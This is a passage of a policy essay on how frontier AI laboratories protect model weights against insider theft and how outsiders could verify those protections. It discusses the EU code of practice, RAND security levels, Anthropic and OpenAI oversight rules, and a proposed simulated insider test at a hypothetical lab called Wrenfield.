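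Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must write a safety and security framework. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document on the website of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, says the required protections include encrypted weights, limits on unmonitored internal access to them, and measures against insider threats. These protections aren't required for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

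The code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring an adversary model, because it asks each signatory to specify the attackers that its security should stop, including insiders. OpenAI's public document is only a summary of its EU framework and doesn't specify these attackers. The complete framework may specify them, but customers and independent researchers can't tell from the summary.

### How secure are the laboratories now?

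The *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the *Frontier Governance Framework* don't claim that either company has reached a particular RAND level. The most direct public estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US laboratories to be able to reach SL5. In a talk on 30 May 2025 (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*), she estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind.

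Thiergart stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. She has worked with people at these companies, so she probably knows more than most outsiders. But she didn't give a level for any particular laboratory or explain how she reached her estimate. Her group also exists to improve security, so she may be inclined to emphasise how much remains to be done.

Thiergart said in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, which supports a low estimate. RAND's SL2 requires companies to keep weights only on servers, so a laboratory that allowed this would fail SL2 whatever other protections it had. She expected the practice to become less common.

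The estimate is about a year and a half old, and OpenAI at least has made large changes since, so it does not measure security today. It is still a reason not to assume that a laboratory has a high level of protection because its policy mentions one. If most laboratories were still working towards SL3 in mid-2025, they could not yet rely on stopping an insider with access to the weights.

Thiergart also doubted that laboratories could copy the methods governments use to protect secrets. She considered US security clearances too slow for the industry and thought extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. If she is right, a law that simply required government-style controls might lead to exemptions or poor compliance instead of better security.

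### Who could check?

Anthropic must have an outside party review a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything. They have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic can't stop them from publishing criticism unless it would reveal confidential information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, can also request a review at any time.

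When Anthropic's models are below the threshold, a review is required only if the Trust asks for one. Separately, a third party reviews each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures worked. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a section on insider risk without testing whether an insider could steal anything.

Staff can report violations anonymously to the official responsible for the policy or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that official. If the complaint is about the official, a board member must be among the recipients. The policy doesn't require this for complaints about the chief executive, but the board receives quarterly updates on all reports.

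OpenAI may send decisions about moving a model from one stage to the next to its internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is separate from the engineers who want to release a model, but it belongs to the organisation it oversees.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) considered how someone outside the companies could check their security. They studied seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such systems need capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Weakness in any of these led to more frequent gaps in security.

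They then outlined three systems for AI and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation. The ratings in this table are their judgements, not measurements.

| Approach | How it would check companies | What happens if a company fails | Security achieved | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards for all high-risk developers | Inspections, audits, government hacking tests, whistleblower reports | Penalties, public disclosure, suspension of operations | High | High |
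| Authorisation to sell AI to the federal government | Outside audits, regular scans for software flaws | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside audits, regular scans for software flaws | Loss of certification, public disclosure | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal checks | No formal penalty | Low | Low |

These approaches would differ in how well they detect insider risk. A scan for software flaws can't find a resentful researcher or an executive who pressures his staff. An inspector could interview those staff in private, and a whistleblower could report the executive. Of these approaches, only government standards would apply to a high-risk developer against its will, which matters if the company's leaders are the adversary.

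Mitch and colleagues raise the serious objection that strict rules could slow innovation, keep out small firms and weaken US companies against foreign competitors. An industry body might write more practical rules because its members understand the work, but those rules would have to be lenient enough for companies to join. Mitch and colleagues suggest choosing between these approaches according to how dangerous frontier AI might become, so people who disagree about the danger will probably disagree about regulation too.

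Voluntary cooperation could still help with insiders. Mitch and colleagues propose giving AI companies more access to the government's programmes for vetting personnel and testing defences. Wrenfield could use the vetting to learn about a job applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service, which an ordinary background check would probably miss.

Whichever approach a country chose, checking a claim about insiders would require a test that starts with an insider's access. Wrenfield could give an outside tester a researcher's usual login, a dummy file the size of its model weights, and a month to try to copy the file to an outside server. It could then publish whether the tester succeeded and how long the security team took to notice, without revealing how its defences work.

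One failed attempt would be weak evidence. If each tester had a 20% chance of success, five independent testers would all fail about 33% of the time (0.8^5). Wrenfield would need many attempts by skilled people, and the result still wouldn't cover an executive who ordered an honest employee to make the copy.

Anthropic planned in 2024 to have outside experts simulate insider attacks, and OpenAI lists outside security tests among its controls. But neither company's policy reports the result of a test in which someone with genuine access to the weights tried to steal them. Without such a result, outsiders can't verify that either company would stop a researcher like the one at Wrenfield.
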